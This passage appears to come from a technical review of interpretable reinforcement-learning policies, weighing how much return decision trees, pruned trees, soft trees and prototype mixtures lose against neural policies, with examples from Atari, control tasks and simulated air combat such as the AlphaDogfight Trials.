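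Kohler and colleagues compared readability using the stand-ins introduced earlier: the time needed to compute one action and the size of the policy in bytes. Both depend heavily on how a programmer writes the policy. A software library can calculate a whole layer of a network in one optimised call, so the measured time depends partly on the library. In the 2024 paper, the same trees took an average of 236 microseconds per action in a standard library and 79 as plain Python, although a person would have the same amount to work out in both cases.

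Kohler and colleagues remove this distortion by rewriting every policy as step-by-step arithmetic, which they call "unfolding". An unfolded linear policy for MountainCar, in which a weak car must climb a hill, computes three weighted sums of the car's position and velocity and picks the action with the largest sum. After unfolding, trees were more readable than networks when measured by computing time, but when measured by size, a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

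For each task, the researchers then ran the best student of each class for 100 new episodes. No class gave the best balance of return and readability on every task. A tree did best on Pong and a small network on LunarLander, where students could become considerably simpler before they lost any return. On Pong, only students above a minimum level of readability solved the game, perhaps because their simplicity kept them from fitting noise in the data. This result compares students only with each other, so it does not show that readable policies beat the teacher.

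No student solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 numbers in each state. Across all tasks, the number of state dimensions was the best predictor of how readable a good policy could be. It accounted for 81 per cent of the importance in a model that predicted computing time and 36 per cent in one that predicted size. With only 16 tasks, this evidence is suggestive at most. Part of the relationship is also automatic, because a linear policy or a network does more arithmetic when it has more inputs.

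Whether a task counts as "solved" also depends on the threshold the researchers chose. For Seaquest they required 2,000 points. They used their own judgement to lower the usual thresholds for some tasks, including one robot task whose default was 3,800 even though an available neural expert scored only 2,200. The 2024 study instead compared students with their own teachers. On its eight Atari games, which included Seaquest, trees with 64 nodes matched or beat the teacher on six and came close on the other two. The two results are compatible because a weak teacher is easier to match than a fixed score.

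### Asking better questions and editing the answers

INTERPRETER, the method in the 2024 paper, lets trees test the difference between two inputs, such as the ball's height minus the paddle's height, as well as single inputs. A difference test can represent the diagonal boundary that an ordinary tree had to approximate with a staircase. On the Atari games, Kohler and colleagues found that no ordinary tree came close to the teacher, even with many nodes, while trees with difference tests often matched it. The differences are easy to understand because they usually represent distances. INTERPRETER also removes inputs that never change, which reduced Seaquest from 172 inputs to 54.

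The method still failed on two of the robot tasks, Walker2d and Hopper, and its trees did not match the teacher on Tennis. A tennis player has to behave differently on each side of the net, so the researchers distilled one tree for each side and added a rule to choose between them. The combined policy outperformed single trees with 32 or 64 nodes.

Because the code was readable, the researchers could also correct a fault that did not show in the return. Rescuing divers is a goal in Seaquest's manual, but the game awards no points for collecting each one, so both the teacher and its copy neglected to bring them to the surface. The researchers added one line that sends the submarine up when it has a diver on board, and the share of episodes in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6 to 98.5 per cent. Lipton gave this kind of mismatch between reward and purpose as a reason for interpretability.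 A comparison of returns alone would not count the repair as an advantage of the readable policy.

### When agreement and return come apart

VIPER's weight has a limitation of its own, which is that it treats every wrong action in a state as if it were the worst one. If firing two seconds late costs little and never firing costs a great deal, VIPER penalises both equally. Dpic, which Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, introduced, charges each action its own cost. The tree minimises

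$$\sum_s \Big[ -A(s, \hat\pi(s)) + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}\big(\hat\pi(s) \neq \pi^*(s)\big) \Big]$$

where A(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) is the advantage of an action over the teacher's usual play, and α is a fixed penalty for any disagreement.

Li and colleagues compared versions of Dpic with older methods on three control tasks at six tree sizes each, and one of their versions had the highest return in 15 of the 18 settings. The comparison was biased towards Dpic because they entered four versions of it and chose α based on the returns it gave. On Acrobot, in which an agent swings up a two-link arm, trees limited to a single node scored as high as −79.0, while the teacher scored −102.0. On MountainCar, the best tree scored −94.2 and the teacher scored −63.2.

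On Pong they also measured how far the states a student visits differ from the teacher's, on a scale where 0 means no difference. Dpic and VIPER earned similar returns, but Dpic stayed much closer to the teacher, at 0.087 against 0.345. A version of VIPER trained only on the teacher's episodes was about as close as Dpic but scored −7.6, while Dpic scored the maximum of 21. High fidelity by this measure was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good return.

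Their hardest test was a commercial fighting game with about 200 numbers in each state. The best Dpic tree averaged 195.2, the neural teacher 194.2 and a cloned tree 187.7, with spreads of 12 to 19 points. The Dpic tree and the teacher were practically indistinguishable, which suggests that a large state does not by itself rule out a readable policy. However, attacks in the Dpic tree depended mostly on where the fighter was in a combination of blows, whereas the cloned tree relied more on distance and available energy. Someone who read only one of the trees could therefore get the wrong idea of what drove the teacher's choices.

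Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) prioritize fidelity in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, FIPE, subtracts a penalty from the student's reward when its choices differ from the teacher's. They tested it on small battles in StarCraft II, the game that Goecks and colleagues adapted for their brigade attack. The table gives their results for battles between equal groups of marines.

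| Student | Agreement, 3 against 3 | Win rate, 3 against 3 | Agreement, 8 against 8 | Win rate, 8 against 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger, tree | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| VIPER, tree | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| FIPE, tree | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| FIPE, nearest neighbours | 92.3% | 94.4% | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| FIPE, support vector machine | 90.3% | 86.2% | 76.9% | 78.8% |

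In the larger battle, the students' agreement with the teacher varies by less than 3 percentage points, while their win rates range from almost zero to nearly 80 per cent. One likely reason is that agreement is averaged over states the teacher visits, so it doesn't measure what a student does after it drifts away from those states. Liu and colleagues attribute VIPER's collapse to its weighting, which discards many samples that a student needs to handle rare and sudden events.

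FIPE's best results in the larger battle also came from policies that were not trees. A nearest-neighbour policy copies the action from the most similar stored cases, and a support vector machine separates actions by a mathematical boundary. Liu and colleagues call both self-explainable, but neither gives an officer a chain of questions to follow. The gap between 24 and 79 per cent suggests that requiring a tree greatly reduced performance here, although a better tree-building algorithm might have closed some of it.

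### Behaviour trees and mental effort

A behaviour tree organises actions into plans and fallbacks. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Model Alignment*, describe a method for building one from a neural agent's recorded episodes. The researchers work at China's National University of Defense Technology and Academy of Military Sciences, but their main tests used Atari games. Their program searches the episodes for a moment that strongly affects the rest, treats it as a subgoal, and divides the task into reaching the subgoal and exploiting it. Episodes without the subgoal become Plan B. The program repeats this within each part and then prunes the tree. The pruning is guided by research suggesting that people can keep track of about four levels.

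The resulting policies scored slightly more than the neural agent on Pong and Freeway, about 1 per cent less on three other games, and 5 per cent less on Boxing, where a decision tree scored 37 per cent less. The policies' conditions may be hard to read, since the input was a processed image of 80 by 80 pixels. The pruning may also be a problem, because the paper describes fallback plans as worth preserving but gives them priority for deletion, and a commander would need them most when the main plan fails.

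Wan and colleagues also asked ten people to answer multiple-choice questions about the policies and to fill in NASA-TLX, a standard mental workload questionnaire. They divided the percentage of correct answers by the effort score. The behaviour tree scored 85 per cent at an effort of 40, a ratio of 2.13, and the decision tree 70 per cent at 50, a ratio of 1.40. A ratio is a risky summary because a policy with only 40 per cent correct answers, at an effort of 15, would beat both. Participants also got 65 per cent right for a neural policy, only 5 points below the decision tree, so they may have been able to answer many of the questions without following the policy's logic.

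### Pruning a tree and checking the return

Developers can also distil a large tree and then prune it. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026), a manuscript still under revision, describes how to remove parts of the tree in small batches. The main algorithm counts how often the policy visits each node, deletes the least-visited ones, and merges neighbouring branches that lead to the same action. It then reruns the smaller policy and, if the average return is too low, restores the batch, splits it in half and tries each half separately. The program records every accepted cut, so a reviewer can see how each one affected the return.

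The paper's introduction calls the acceptance rule a non-inferiority test, but it is a moving threshold on the average return. Suppose the original tree scores 200 and the developers allow a fall of 5 per cent per step and 20 per cent in total. The first cut must leave a return of at least 190. If it leaves 192, the next cut may lower the return to about 182, and cutting can continue until the return reaches 160. The rule does not account for chance. In a version of LunarLander with continuous controls, the full tree averaged 236.5 with a spread of 95.5. If that spread is a standard deviation and each re-run covers 100 episodes, the average has a standard error of almost 10 points, nearly as large as a 5 per cent margin. Keeping the cuts that score well also favours lucky runs.

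The same example shows how noisy the results are. The tree reached 90 per cent of the teacher's return with 1,024 leaves, 52 per cent with 116 and 78 per cent with 32. In the ordinary version of LunarLander, the unpruned tree scored 233 and its teacher 149. Ringer and Tokic suggest the teacher may have overfitted. The copies did much worse on two robot tasks. On HalfCheetah, a tree with up to 1,024 leaves earned 56 per cent of the teacher's return, although the 2024 INTERPRETER study reported matching its teacher there with far smaller trees. Ringer and Tokic based their distillation on that study, so apparently minor implementation choices can affect how much performance a readable policy appears to lose.

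Deleting rarely used branches is especially risky in military systems, because a rare branch may handle an emergency. Ringer and Tokic check the return after each cut because some seldom-visited nodes matter. That check protects a branch only if the emergency it handles occurs during the re-run. For example, an air-defence policy could lose its response to a simultaneous attack from two directions without any change in its average score if no test episode included such an attack.

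### What the stand-ins miss

Kohler and colleagues support their stand-ins by showing that these measures reproduce some broad findings from studies with people, such as that trees of different sizes differ in readability. This justifies using the stand-ins to discard clearly unsuitable candidates, but it does not show that a policy half the size is twice as easy to understand. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that a larger tree can be more readable than a smaller one if its attributes are clear.

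Computing time has a similar weakness, because a computer multiplies a velocity by −30.830 about as easily as it compares the velocity with zero, while a person finds the multiplication harder. Fidelity does not measure human understanding at all, since an enormous decision tree could copy the neural policy perfectly and still be unreadable.

Verification time measures how long a computer takes to prove that a policy has some property. In LunarLander, for example, the question might be whether the craft ever pushes downwards when it is close to the ground. Kohler and colleagues generated 500 such questions at random for each task and found that the time to answer them fell exponentially as networks became more readable by the study's other measures. They tested only networks, because trees need different software and the times would not be comparable. The result therefore gives little evidence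 about whether a tree is easier to understand than a network.

Being able to verify a policy is still valuable in itself. Bastani and colleagues used a solver to check their tree for toy Pong, which had scored perfectly in ordinary play. The solver found a starting position from which the tree would lose, and making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem. A defence ministry could similarly check whether any state with a valid friendly identification code leads to "engage", and obtain a proof even for a tree too large for anyone to read. Proving that a policy never loses over a whole engagement is much harder, because the solver also needs an exact model of what happens after each action. Bastani and colleagues could write such a model for the bouncing ball in toy Pong, but they had none for Atari Pong, and nobody has one for how an enemy commander will respond.

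## Benchmark experiments that train a readable policy from the start

Copying ties a small tree to its teacher's plan, so some researchers train the readable policy directly. *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (Akrour, Tateo and Peters, 2020) illustrates the advantage with a robot whose policy is too simple for running. If the robot imitates a runner, it will probably fall over, but it may still reach its goal by crawling. An agent that learns with a readable policy from the start can discover crawling by trial and error, because its training depends on that policy's own return.

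A readable policy such as a decision tree is hard to train from the start because most training methods improve a policy in small steps. They compute a gradient, which measures how the return would change if each number in the policy shifted slightly. A slight shift in a network's weights slightly changes how likely the network is to choose each action. In a tree, moving a threshold from 60 to 61 seconds leaves the action the same in most states but switches it completely in a few. Changing a question from range to speed can't be done in small steps.

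### Growing a tree one question at a time

Roth, Topin and colleagues (2019), in *Conservative Q-Improvement*, do without gradients. Their algorithm, CQI, starts with a single leaf, so it treats every state alike. As the agent acts, CQI estimates the value of each action at each leaf. It also estimates what the agent would gain from each question that it could add there:

$$\Delta Q = V\Big[v_L\big(\max_a Q_L(a) - Q(a_t)\big) + v_R\big(\max_a Q_R(a) - Q(a_t)\big)\Big]$$

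V reflects how often the agent reaches the leaf, and v_L and v_R reflect how often it would fall on each side of the new question. Q(a_t) is the value of the current action without the question, and Q_L and Q_R are the values on each side if the question is added.

Suppose an air-defence tree engages every threat, and half the threats are missiles and half are drones. If adding a question about the type of threat would gain nothing against missiles and 2 points against drones, ΔQ is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. CQI adds the question only if ΔQ exceeds a threshold. Otherwise the threshold shrinks, by 0.01 per cent per step in the experiments. It returns to its starting value after each new question. If the threshold starts at 10, it takes about 23,000 steps to fall below 1, at which point CQI can add this question.

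Roth and colleagues tested CQI on RobotNav, in which a simulated robot steers around obstacles to a goal. They compared CQI with the Pyeatt method, an older algorithm that adds a question when a leaf's value estimates seem to come from two different groups, even if the question wouldn't improve the policy.

| Method | Average number of nodes | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Pyeatt method | 194.2 | −75.7 |
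| CQI, tuned for return | 20.2 | −18.6 |
| CQI, tuned for size | 7 | −27.2 |

One failed run in ten explains most of the difference between the two versions of CQI. In the other nine runs, the seven-node trees averaged −18.8, about as good as trees three times their size. The training schedule may partly explain why they were so small. These runs started from a threshold of 10 million, which takes about 161,000 steps to fall to 1. If each question is worth about 1 point, 500,000 training steps allow time to add three questions, and a tree with three questions has seven nodes. With starting thresholds above 100 million, the return fell below −100 because training ended before the agent could add the questions it needed.

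The experiment had no neural policy for comparison, so it doesn't measure how much performance is lost by using an interpretable one. It does show that a larger tree can perform worse as well as being harder to read. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) object that methods of this kind cannot change a question once they have added it, which makes early mistakes hard to correct.

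### Soft questions and the cost of hardening them

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, make gradients usable by replacing each yes-or-no answer with a degree of yes:

$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\beta\cdot x-\varphi)}}$$

Here x is the list of inputs, β gives each input a weight, φ is the threshold and α sets how sharply μ changes near that threshold. If μ is 0.7, one branch counts for 70 per cent of the decision and the other for 30 per cent. The tree's output blends the actions at all the leaves and changes smoothly with every weight, so developers can train the tree like a neural network.

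The training method can affect which threshold a decision tree learns. Silva and colleagues studied a four-state task where the tree needed only one threshold. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, had five thresholds at which training could stall, and only one was correct. Policy-gradient training, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, had only one, and it was very close to the correct threshold.

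A soft tree is difficult to read because every question uses a weighted combination of all the inputs and every leaf contributes to the action. Developers therefore harden the tree after training. In each question, they keep only the input with the largest weight, rescale the threshold, and replace the graded answer with a yes or no. At each leaf, they keep only the most probable action.

Hardening can add avoidable error, as the earlier diagonal rule, "engage if scaled range is less than scaled speed", shows. Suppose training produces one soft question with a weight of 1 on speed, −0.9 on range and a threshold of zero. The soft tree favours engaging whenever speed exceeds 0.9 times range, which is wrong for 5 per cent of states. Speed has the larger weight, so hardening removes range and leaves the question "is scaled speed greater than zero?", to which the answer is always yes. The hardened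 tree therefore engages everything and is wrong for 50 per cent of states, twice the error of the best tree with one ordinary question, which is wrong for 25 per cent.

Hardening also stops the tree from averaging its leaves' actions. If a soft question gives a weight of 0.6 to "turn 10 degrees left" and 0.4 to "turn 10 degrees right", the aircraft turns 2 degrees left before hardening and 10 degrees left after it.

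*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) and *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) each measured trees before and after hardening them. The table gives some of their results.

| Study | Task | Return of soft tree | Return of hardened tree |
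|---|---|---|---|
| Paleja and colleagues | Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 | 5 |
| Paleja and colleagues | Lunar Lander, continuous controls | 226 | −452 |
| Paleja and colleagues | Driving on a multi-lane ring | 1,248 | 665 |
| Marton and colleagues | CartPole | 500 | 128 |
| Marton and colleagues | Pendulum | −310 | −1,343 |
| Marton and colleagues | DistShift, a small grid maze | 0.954 | 0.932 |

Both studies use these losses to argue for their own methods, and Silva is an author of both. The loss was not large in the maze, and Silva and colleagues report hardened trees that earned up to seven times the average reward of a tree trained in batches. But a soft tree's return is a poor predictor of the return of the hardened tree that an officer would read.

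### Training the hard tree itself

Paleja and colleagues avoid the problem with the straight-through trick. The tree gives hard answers whenever the agent acts, but the program computes the gradient as if the answers were soft. In their worked example, a question has inputs of 2 and 3, weights of 2 and 1, and a threshold of 1. The program keeps the input with the larger weight and computes 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, which corresponds to a soft answer of 0.95, and the agent takes the "yes" branch outright. The gradient also covers the unused input, so training can switch the question to that input later. The gradient is only approximate, but people will read the same tree that earned the reward in training.

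Interpretable continuous control trees, or ICCTs, end in short formulas because tasks such as steering and throttle control need a numerical output. In one tree for Lunar Lander, a formula sets the main engine to 2.1 times the craft's angle plus 0.2 when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 metres per second and the craft is rotating in the positive direction. Developers decide in advance how many inputs each formula may use.

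SYMPOL, the method of Marton and colleagues, uses the same trick to train ordinary trees, which name an action or a fixed number at each leaf. It works with PPO, a popular algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. Trees are unstable to train because a new question at the top can send every state down a different path, so SYMPOL collects more experience between updates as training proceeds. It also uses a neural network to estimate how good each state is. Nobody needs to read this network because it plays no part in choosing actions after training. When the researchers gave the policy and this estimator the same architecture, SYMPOL's average score on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.99 to 0.08.

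On the control tasks, SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes after redundant branches were removed. They matched the neural policy on CartPole and came close on Acrobot and MountainCar. On one grid maze with lava, the tree scored 0.953 and the network 0.760, so the network must have been poorly trained. But on Lunar Lander, the tree scored −57 and the network 241. Marton and colleagues are right that SYMPOL avoids the "information loss" of converting one policy into another, but its trees can still perform much worse than a network.

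Marton and colleagues, and later *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), suggest that decision trees suit tasks whose states consist of categories, such as whether the next square contains lava. By that reasoning, a readable policy should lose less performance when choosing between named manoeuvres on a gridded map than when flying an aircraft.

Reading a SYMPOL tree also exposed a fault that was not apparent from its score. In DistShift, the agent must avoid lava and reach a goal, which stays in the same corner throughout training. The tree scored adequately, but the researchers could see from its questions that it had learned to follow the wall and had no rule for getting around lava. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. They retrained it with random positions, and the new tree solved the changed mazes. DistShift is designed to provoke this kind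 of failure, so the researchers knew what to look for, and an officer reading an unfamiliar policy would find such a fault harder to spot.

### How to draw and read a trade-off curve

Paleja and colleagues varied how much of the input their Lunar Lander policies could use. The trees in the table below all have eight leaves. Returns are averages over five training runs, with standard errors, and a return above 200 counts as a successful landing. The best neural policy, with 68,610 parameters, scored 298.5.

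| Inputs in each leaf's formula | Return | Shortfall from the best network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190.1 ± 13.7 | 108.4 |
| 2 | 258.4 ± 7.0 | 40.1 |
| 3 | 275.8 ± 1.5 | 22.7 |
| All 8 | 300.5 ± 1.2 | −2.0 |

Each policy is a point on a graph with complexity on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical axis. The curve excludes any policy that another one beats on return without being more complex. The remaining points form the Pareto frontier, on which a higher return always requires more complexity.

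A second input adds 68 points, a third adds 17, and the last five add about 5 each. If a successful landing is enough, two inputs are the sensible choice. One input might also be enough, since its average is less than one standard error below 200, and a few more training runs could settle the question.

The researchers also fixed the formulas at two inputs and varied the tree from 2 to 32 leaves. As the tree grew, return rose only slightly and the tree became much harder to read. A developer who needed more return on this task should therefore add inputs to the formulas before adding questions to the tree. Paleja and colleagues prove that an ICCT with enough leaves can approximate any continuous policy, but a tree of that size may not be readable.

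The choice of horizontal axis can change which policies look worthwhile. A tree with 32 leaves, each giving a fixed output instead of a formula, scored 192.4. If the axis shows inputs per formula, this tree beats the one-input tree in the table because it has no formula inputs and scores slightly more. It looks poor if the axis shows parameters, because it has 157, while the three-input tree has 133 and scores 275.8. Neither count measures whether an officer would rather answer five simple questions or answer three and then do some arithmetic.

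A trade-off curve can also reveal poor training. Raising the limit on inputs per formula cannot lower the best possible return, because a formula can ignore the extra inputs. Yet on the multi-lane driving task, 16-leaf trees scored 1,280 with two inputs per formula and 1,249 with all inputs. The drop is about four standard errors, so the larger policies probably fell short of their best possible return because they were harder to train.

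Paleja and colleagues report that ICCTs beat neural policies by 33 per cent on the same task. That figure is the margin over the average of three networks, one of which had only 221 parameters and scored 646. The margin over the best of the three is about 3 per cent.

Policies with similar returns can also differ in safety. On a simulated stretch of I-94 in Michigan, a four-leaf ICCT with two inputs per formula scored a return of 911 and made no unsafe lane changes in ten test episodes. A small network scored 907 but made 13 unsafe lane changes. With one input per formula, the four-leaf tree scored 859 and made 30. A curve of return alone would make the first two policies look almost equal, so a developer should draw a separate curve for each kind of failure that users care about.

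### Policies made of remembered situations

Akrour and colleagues use a mixture of interpretable experts instead of a tree. Each expert consists of a prototype, which is a situation the agent actually met in training, and one action to take there. In a new situation s, the policy averages the actions a_i according to how close s is to each prototype s_i:

$$\mu(s) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, a_i}{1+\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = c_i\, e^{-\tau\lVert s-s_i\rVert^2}$$

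The policy learns c_i, the importance of each prototype, during training, while τ is a constant that controls how quickly a prototype's influence fades with distance. The 1 in the denominator is the weight of a default action of zero. Suppose that in an aircraft's current situation, a prototype that turns 10 degrees left has a weight of 3 and one that turns 10 degrees right has a weight of 1. The policy turns (30 − 10)/5 = 4 degrees left. If no prototype is close, the weights are tiny and the output is near zero. An officer could therefore use low weights as a warning that the agent is in an unfamiliar situation.

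The researchers used gradients to adjust the actions and importances but not the prototypes. When they adjusted the prototypes this way too, the policy became much harder to interpret. Their algorithm instead chooses prototypes by searching recorded states for a set that covers the agent's experience without much overlap.

Akrour and colleagues compared the method with neural policies trained by PPO and a related algorithm, TRPO, on seven tasks with 25 runs each. With the largest number of prototypes tested, 20 or 40 depending on the task, the mixture beat PPO on five tasks and TRPO on two. With the smallest number, 5 or 10, both neural policies beat it on all seven. They found the smaller mixtures much easier to inspect and concluded that gaining interpretability meant losing "a bit of performance".

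The loss in performance varied a lot by task. Ten prototypes were enough for a four-legged robot to walk, although 28 numbers describe its state. A two-legged robot never learned to walk, even with 40 prototypes, and only kept its balance. An officer might well recognise a prototype such as "two fighters approaching from the north", but could hardly calculate how far it is from the present situation across 28 numbers.

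### Direct training compared with copying

Three of the studies trained trees directly and also copied neural policies into trees. The table shows some of their results. For Paleja and colleagues, it uses the directly trained trees with fixed outputs, because the copied trees had no formulas.

| Study | Task | Copied tree | Directly trained tree | Best neural policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paleja and colleagues | Inverted Pendulum | 777 | 984 | 1,000 |
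| Paleja and colleagues | Lunar Lander, continuous controls | 185 | 192 | 299 |
| Paleja and colleagues | Driving on a figure-of-eight road | 1,114 | 1,004 | 1,104 |
| Marton and colleagues | Lunar Lander | −150 | −57 | 241 |
| Marton and colleagues | Pendulum | −854 | −323 | −191 |
| Vos and Verwer | CartPole | 367 | 494 | 493 |
| Vos and Verwer | Pendulum, two actions | −207 | −628 | −149 |

The comparison by Paleja and colleagues is the most even, because the trees were of similar size and the copies came from DAgger with a large network as teacher. Direct training and copying each had the higher average on three of the six tasks, and several differences were too small to distinguish from noise. Direct training avoids the need to train a teacher, but on these tasks it didn't reliably produce a better plain tree.

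Marton and colleagues found a larger advantage for direct training, but their comparison favoured it. They ran 60 tuning trials each for SYMPOL and the neural policy, but report no separate tuning for the copied trees, which learned from only 25 of the teacher's episodes. They call the copying method a version of DAgger, but their appendix describes plain behaviour cloning, which has the drift problem that DAgger corrects. The copies had many more nodes than SYMPOL's trees, so small size does not explain their poor scores. Ringer and Tokic's unpruned copy scored 233 on the ordinary version of Lunar Lander, so the −150 that Marton and colleagues report for their copies is unlikely to be the best that copying can do. VIPER, which Marton and colleagues added to the comparison, scored −169 on the same task as their copies, which suggests that better weighting alone would not have closed the gap.

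Vos and Verwer's DTPO builds a new tree in every round of training. It computes how the gradient would change the current tree's action probabilities and fits a new tree to the changed values, so it can revise any earlier question. They limited both DTPO and VIPER to 16 leaves. VIPER needs a teacher trained by Q-learning, and on CartPole that teacher scored only 306, while a PPO network scored 493. VIPER's tree beat its teacher there. DTPO's advantage on CartPole may come from the teacher's weakness as much as from direct training. On Pendulum, the Q-learning teacher scored −154, and VIPER's tree was far better than DTPO's.

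On Pendulum, DTPO's 16-leaf tree lost about 480 points, but at least 420 of them were due to a shortfall in training rather than the limit on leaves, because the copied tree had the same limit and did not lose them. An experiment that used only direct training would have attributed the whole loss to the limit.

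## Experiments in simulated combat

In combat simulations, developers seldom restrict the agent to a decision tree. They usually give it a short list of named manoeuvres or tactics, and separate controllers fly whichever one it picks. Four studies report win rates for agents of this kind. Three also tested agents without this hierarchy, but none kept the rest of the training the same, so none isolates the restriction's effect on performance. Other work on combat agents displays explanations without measuring a trade-off.

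### Choosing a manoeuvre instead of moving the stick

Researchers call each item on the agent's list an option. An option consists of the situations in which it may start, a controller that carries it out, and a condition for stopping. "Attack", for example, might be available at any time, steer the aircraft towards the enemy's tail, and stop after a few seconds or when either aircraft is shot down. The upper level then chooses again.

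Limiting an agent to manoeuvres that last several steps can make good behaviour much easier to find. Suppose an aircraft turns left or right at each of ten steps, and reaches the enemy's tail only if it turns left every time. An untrained agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts. If its only options are "turn left for ten steps" and "turn right for ten steps", it succeeds half the time. But if the best path is six turns to the left and four to the right, the agent can't fly it with either option, however long it trains.

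A hierarchy can therefore lower the best possible return and still raise the return that training achieves. Let π̂ be the trained hierarchical policy and π̂_U the trained unrestricted one. With the other symbols as before,

$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi_U) = \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi_U)\big] - \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^*_I)\big] - \big[J(\pi^*_I) - J(\hat\pi)\big]$$

The first bracket is the unrestricted policy's training shortfall, the second is how much the hierarchy lowers the best achievable performance, and the third is the hierarchical policy's training shortfall. The hierarchical agent does better whenever the first bracket is larger than the other two together, so it can do better even when the hierarchy lowers the best achievable performance.

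### Eight manoeuvres against a scripted opponent

Han, Cheng and Lv (2024), in *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight*, trained an agent to fly a simulated F-16 in one-against-one fights. Once a second, a neural network takes in 12 numbers, such as height, speed and the angle to the opponent, and picks one of eight manoeuvres. Six of these are flying towards the opponent, pointing the nose at it, flying straight, climbing, pulling up into a loop, and rolling over and diving out in the opposite direction. The other two are the high and low yo-yo, which trade speed for height or height for speed during a chase. Hand-written control laws then adjust the throttle, elevator, ailerons and rudder 100 times a second.

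The opponent was a hand-written decision tree that chose from the same eight manoeuvres. Over 400 random starting positions, the agent won 85.75 per cent of fights and lost 9.25 per cent. The agent came from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run would probably do worse. The researchers also tested it against altered versions of the opponent that were not used in training.

| Opponent's rules | Agent wins | Agent loses |
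|---|---|---|
| All rules, as in training | 85.75% | 9.25% |
| Without yo-yos | 85.5% | 9.5% |
| Without escape manoeuvres | 70% | 15.25% |
| Without self-protection | 55.75% | 31.25% |

The opponent's self-protection rule makes it climb when it drops below 1,000 metres and fly straight when it is too slow. Removing this rule made the opponent much harder to beat, because the agent had learned to exploit the rule by diving, drawing the opponent below 1,000 metres, and getting behind it as it climbed. Han and colleagues rightly present this "Dive and Chase" tactic as a discovery, but it also means that much of the 85.75 per cent depends on a single rule in a single opponent.

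Han and colleagues compared two ways of choosing among the same eight manoeuvres, a neural network and a readable tree, and the network won easily. The comparison is unfair to trees, since nobody optimised this one and the network trained against it for half a million steps. They did not train an agent that moves the controls directly, so the performance lost by limiting it to eight manoeuvres is unknown.

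The interpretation mentioned in the paper's title is post hoc. The researchers replayed two fights and explained what the agent did. In one, it made a low yo-yo each time the aircraft passed each other and used the speed gained in the dive to turn faster than its opponent. Two selected fights cannot show how often the agent wins for this reason.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA created the AlphaDogfight Trials to test whether AI agents could learn basic fighter manoeuvres (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022, *AlphaDogfight Trials*). Eight teams entered agents that flew simulated F-16s in JSBSim, an open-source model of flight dynamics. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes PHANG-MAN, Lockheed Martin's hierarchical agent, which came second.

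PHANG-MAN has three neural policies at its lower level. One maneuvers for a position behind the opponent that is hard to shake off. The aggressive shooter takes the most damaging shots even if they leave it exposed, and the conservative shooter gives priority to keeping a scoring position. Ten times a second, another network selects which of the three is in control. Each policy can fight a whole engagement by itself, so the team could test the complete agent against individual policies. In 100 fights against the conservative shooter, the complete agent won 62 and lost 26. Against the aggressive shooter, it won 65 and lost 16.

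These results suggest that switching between policies is better than relying on either shooter, but they are weaker evidence about hierarchies in general. The shooters had trained only from positions where one aircraft already had the other in its gunsight, while the tests also included neutral starts. The selector had practised against these same policies. The team also picked this version of the selector from 13 because it had the best record against three opponents, two of which were the shooters. Pope and colleagues did not report testing the selector against a single policy trained from every kind of start with the same reward.

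PHANG-MAN beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course 5–0. Between equal opponents, that would happen by chance about once in 32 matches. The simulator also gave the agents the opponent's exact position and speed, which a real aircraft's sensors could not do.

In the final, PHANG-MAN lost to an agent from Heron Systems, which also beat the human pilot 5–0. Janes' *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win* reports the company's explanation that its agent learned everything from controlling the aircraft to making tactical decisions, while rivals used expert systems or hybrid hierarchies. The result shows that an agent can learn this task well without a hierarchy, but it doesn't prove that Lockheed Martin lost because its agent used one, since the teams differed in many other ways.

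### Teams of aircraft

Fights between teams are harder to learn because the number of possible situations multiplies with each added aircraft. Researchers at IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano, and Armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency, have built hierarchical agents for these fights in two simulators. In both, a neural "commander" chooses a tactic for each aircraft, and other neural policies fly the aircraft.

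In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) used a simple simulator in which every aircraft stays at the same height. The opponents had similar fight and escape policies but chose between them at random, fighting about three times as often as they fled. The researchers varied the commander's list of choices and ran 1,000 three-against-three fights for each version.

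| Commander's choices for each aircraft | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the nearest opponent, or escape | 53.5% | 18.4% |
| Attack either of the two nearest, or escape | 63.7% | 16.2% |
| Attack any of the three nearest, or escape | 48.2% | 26.3% |

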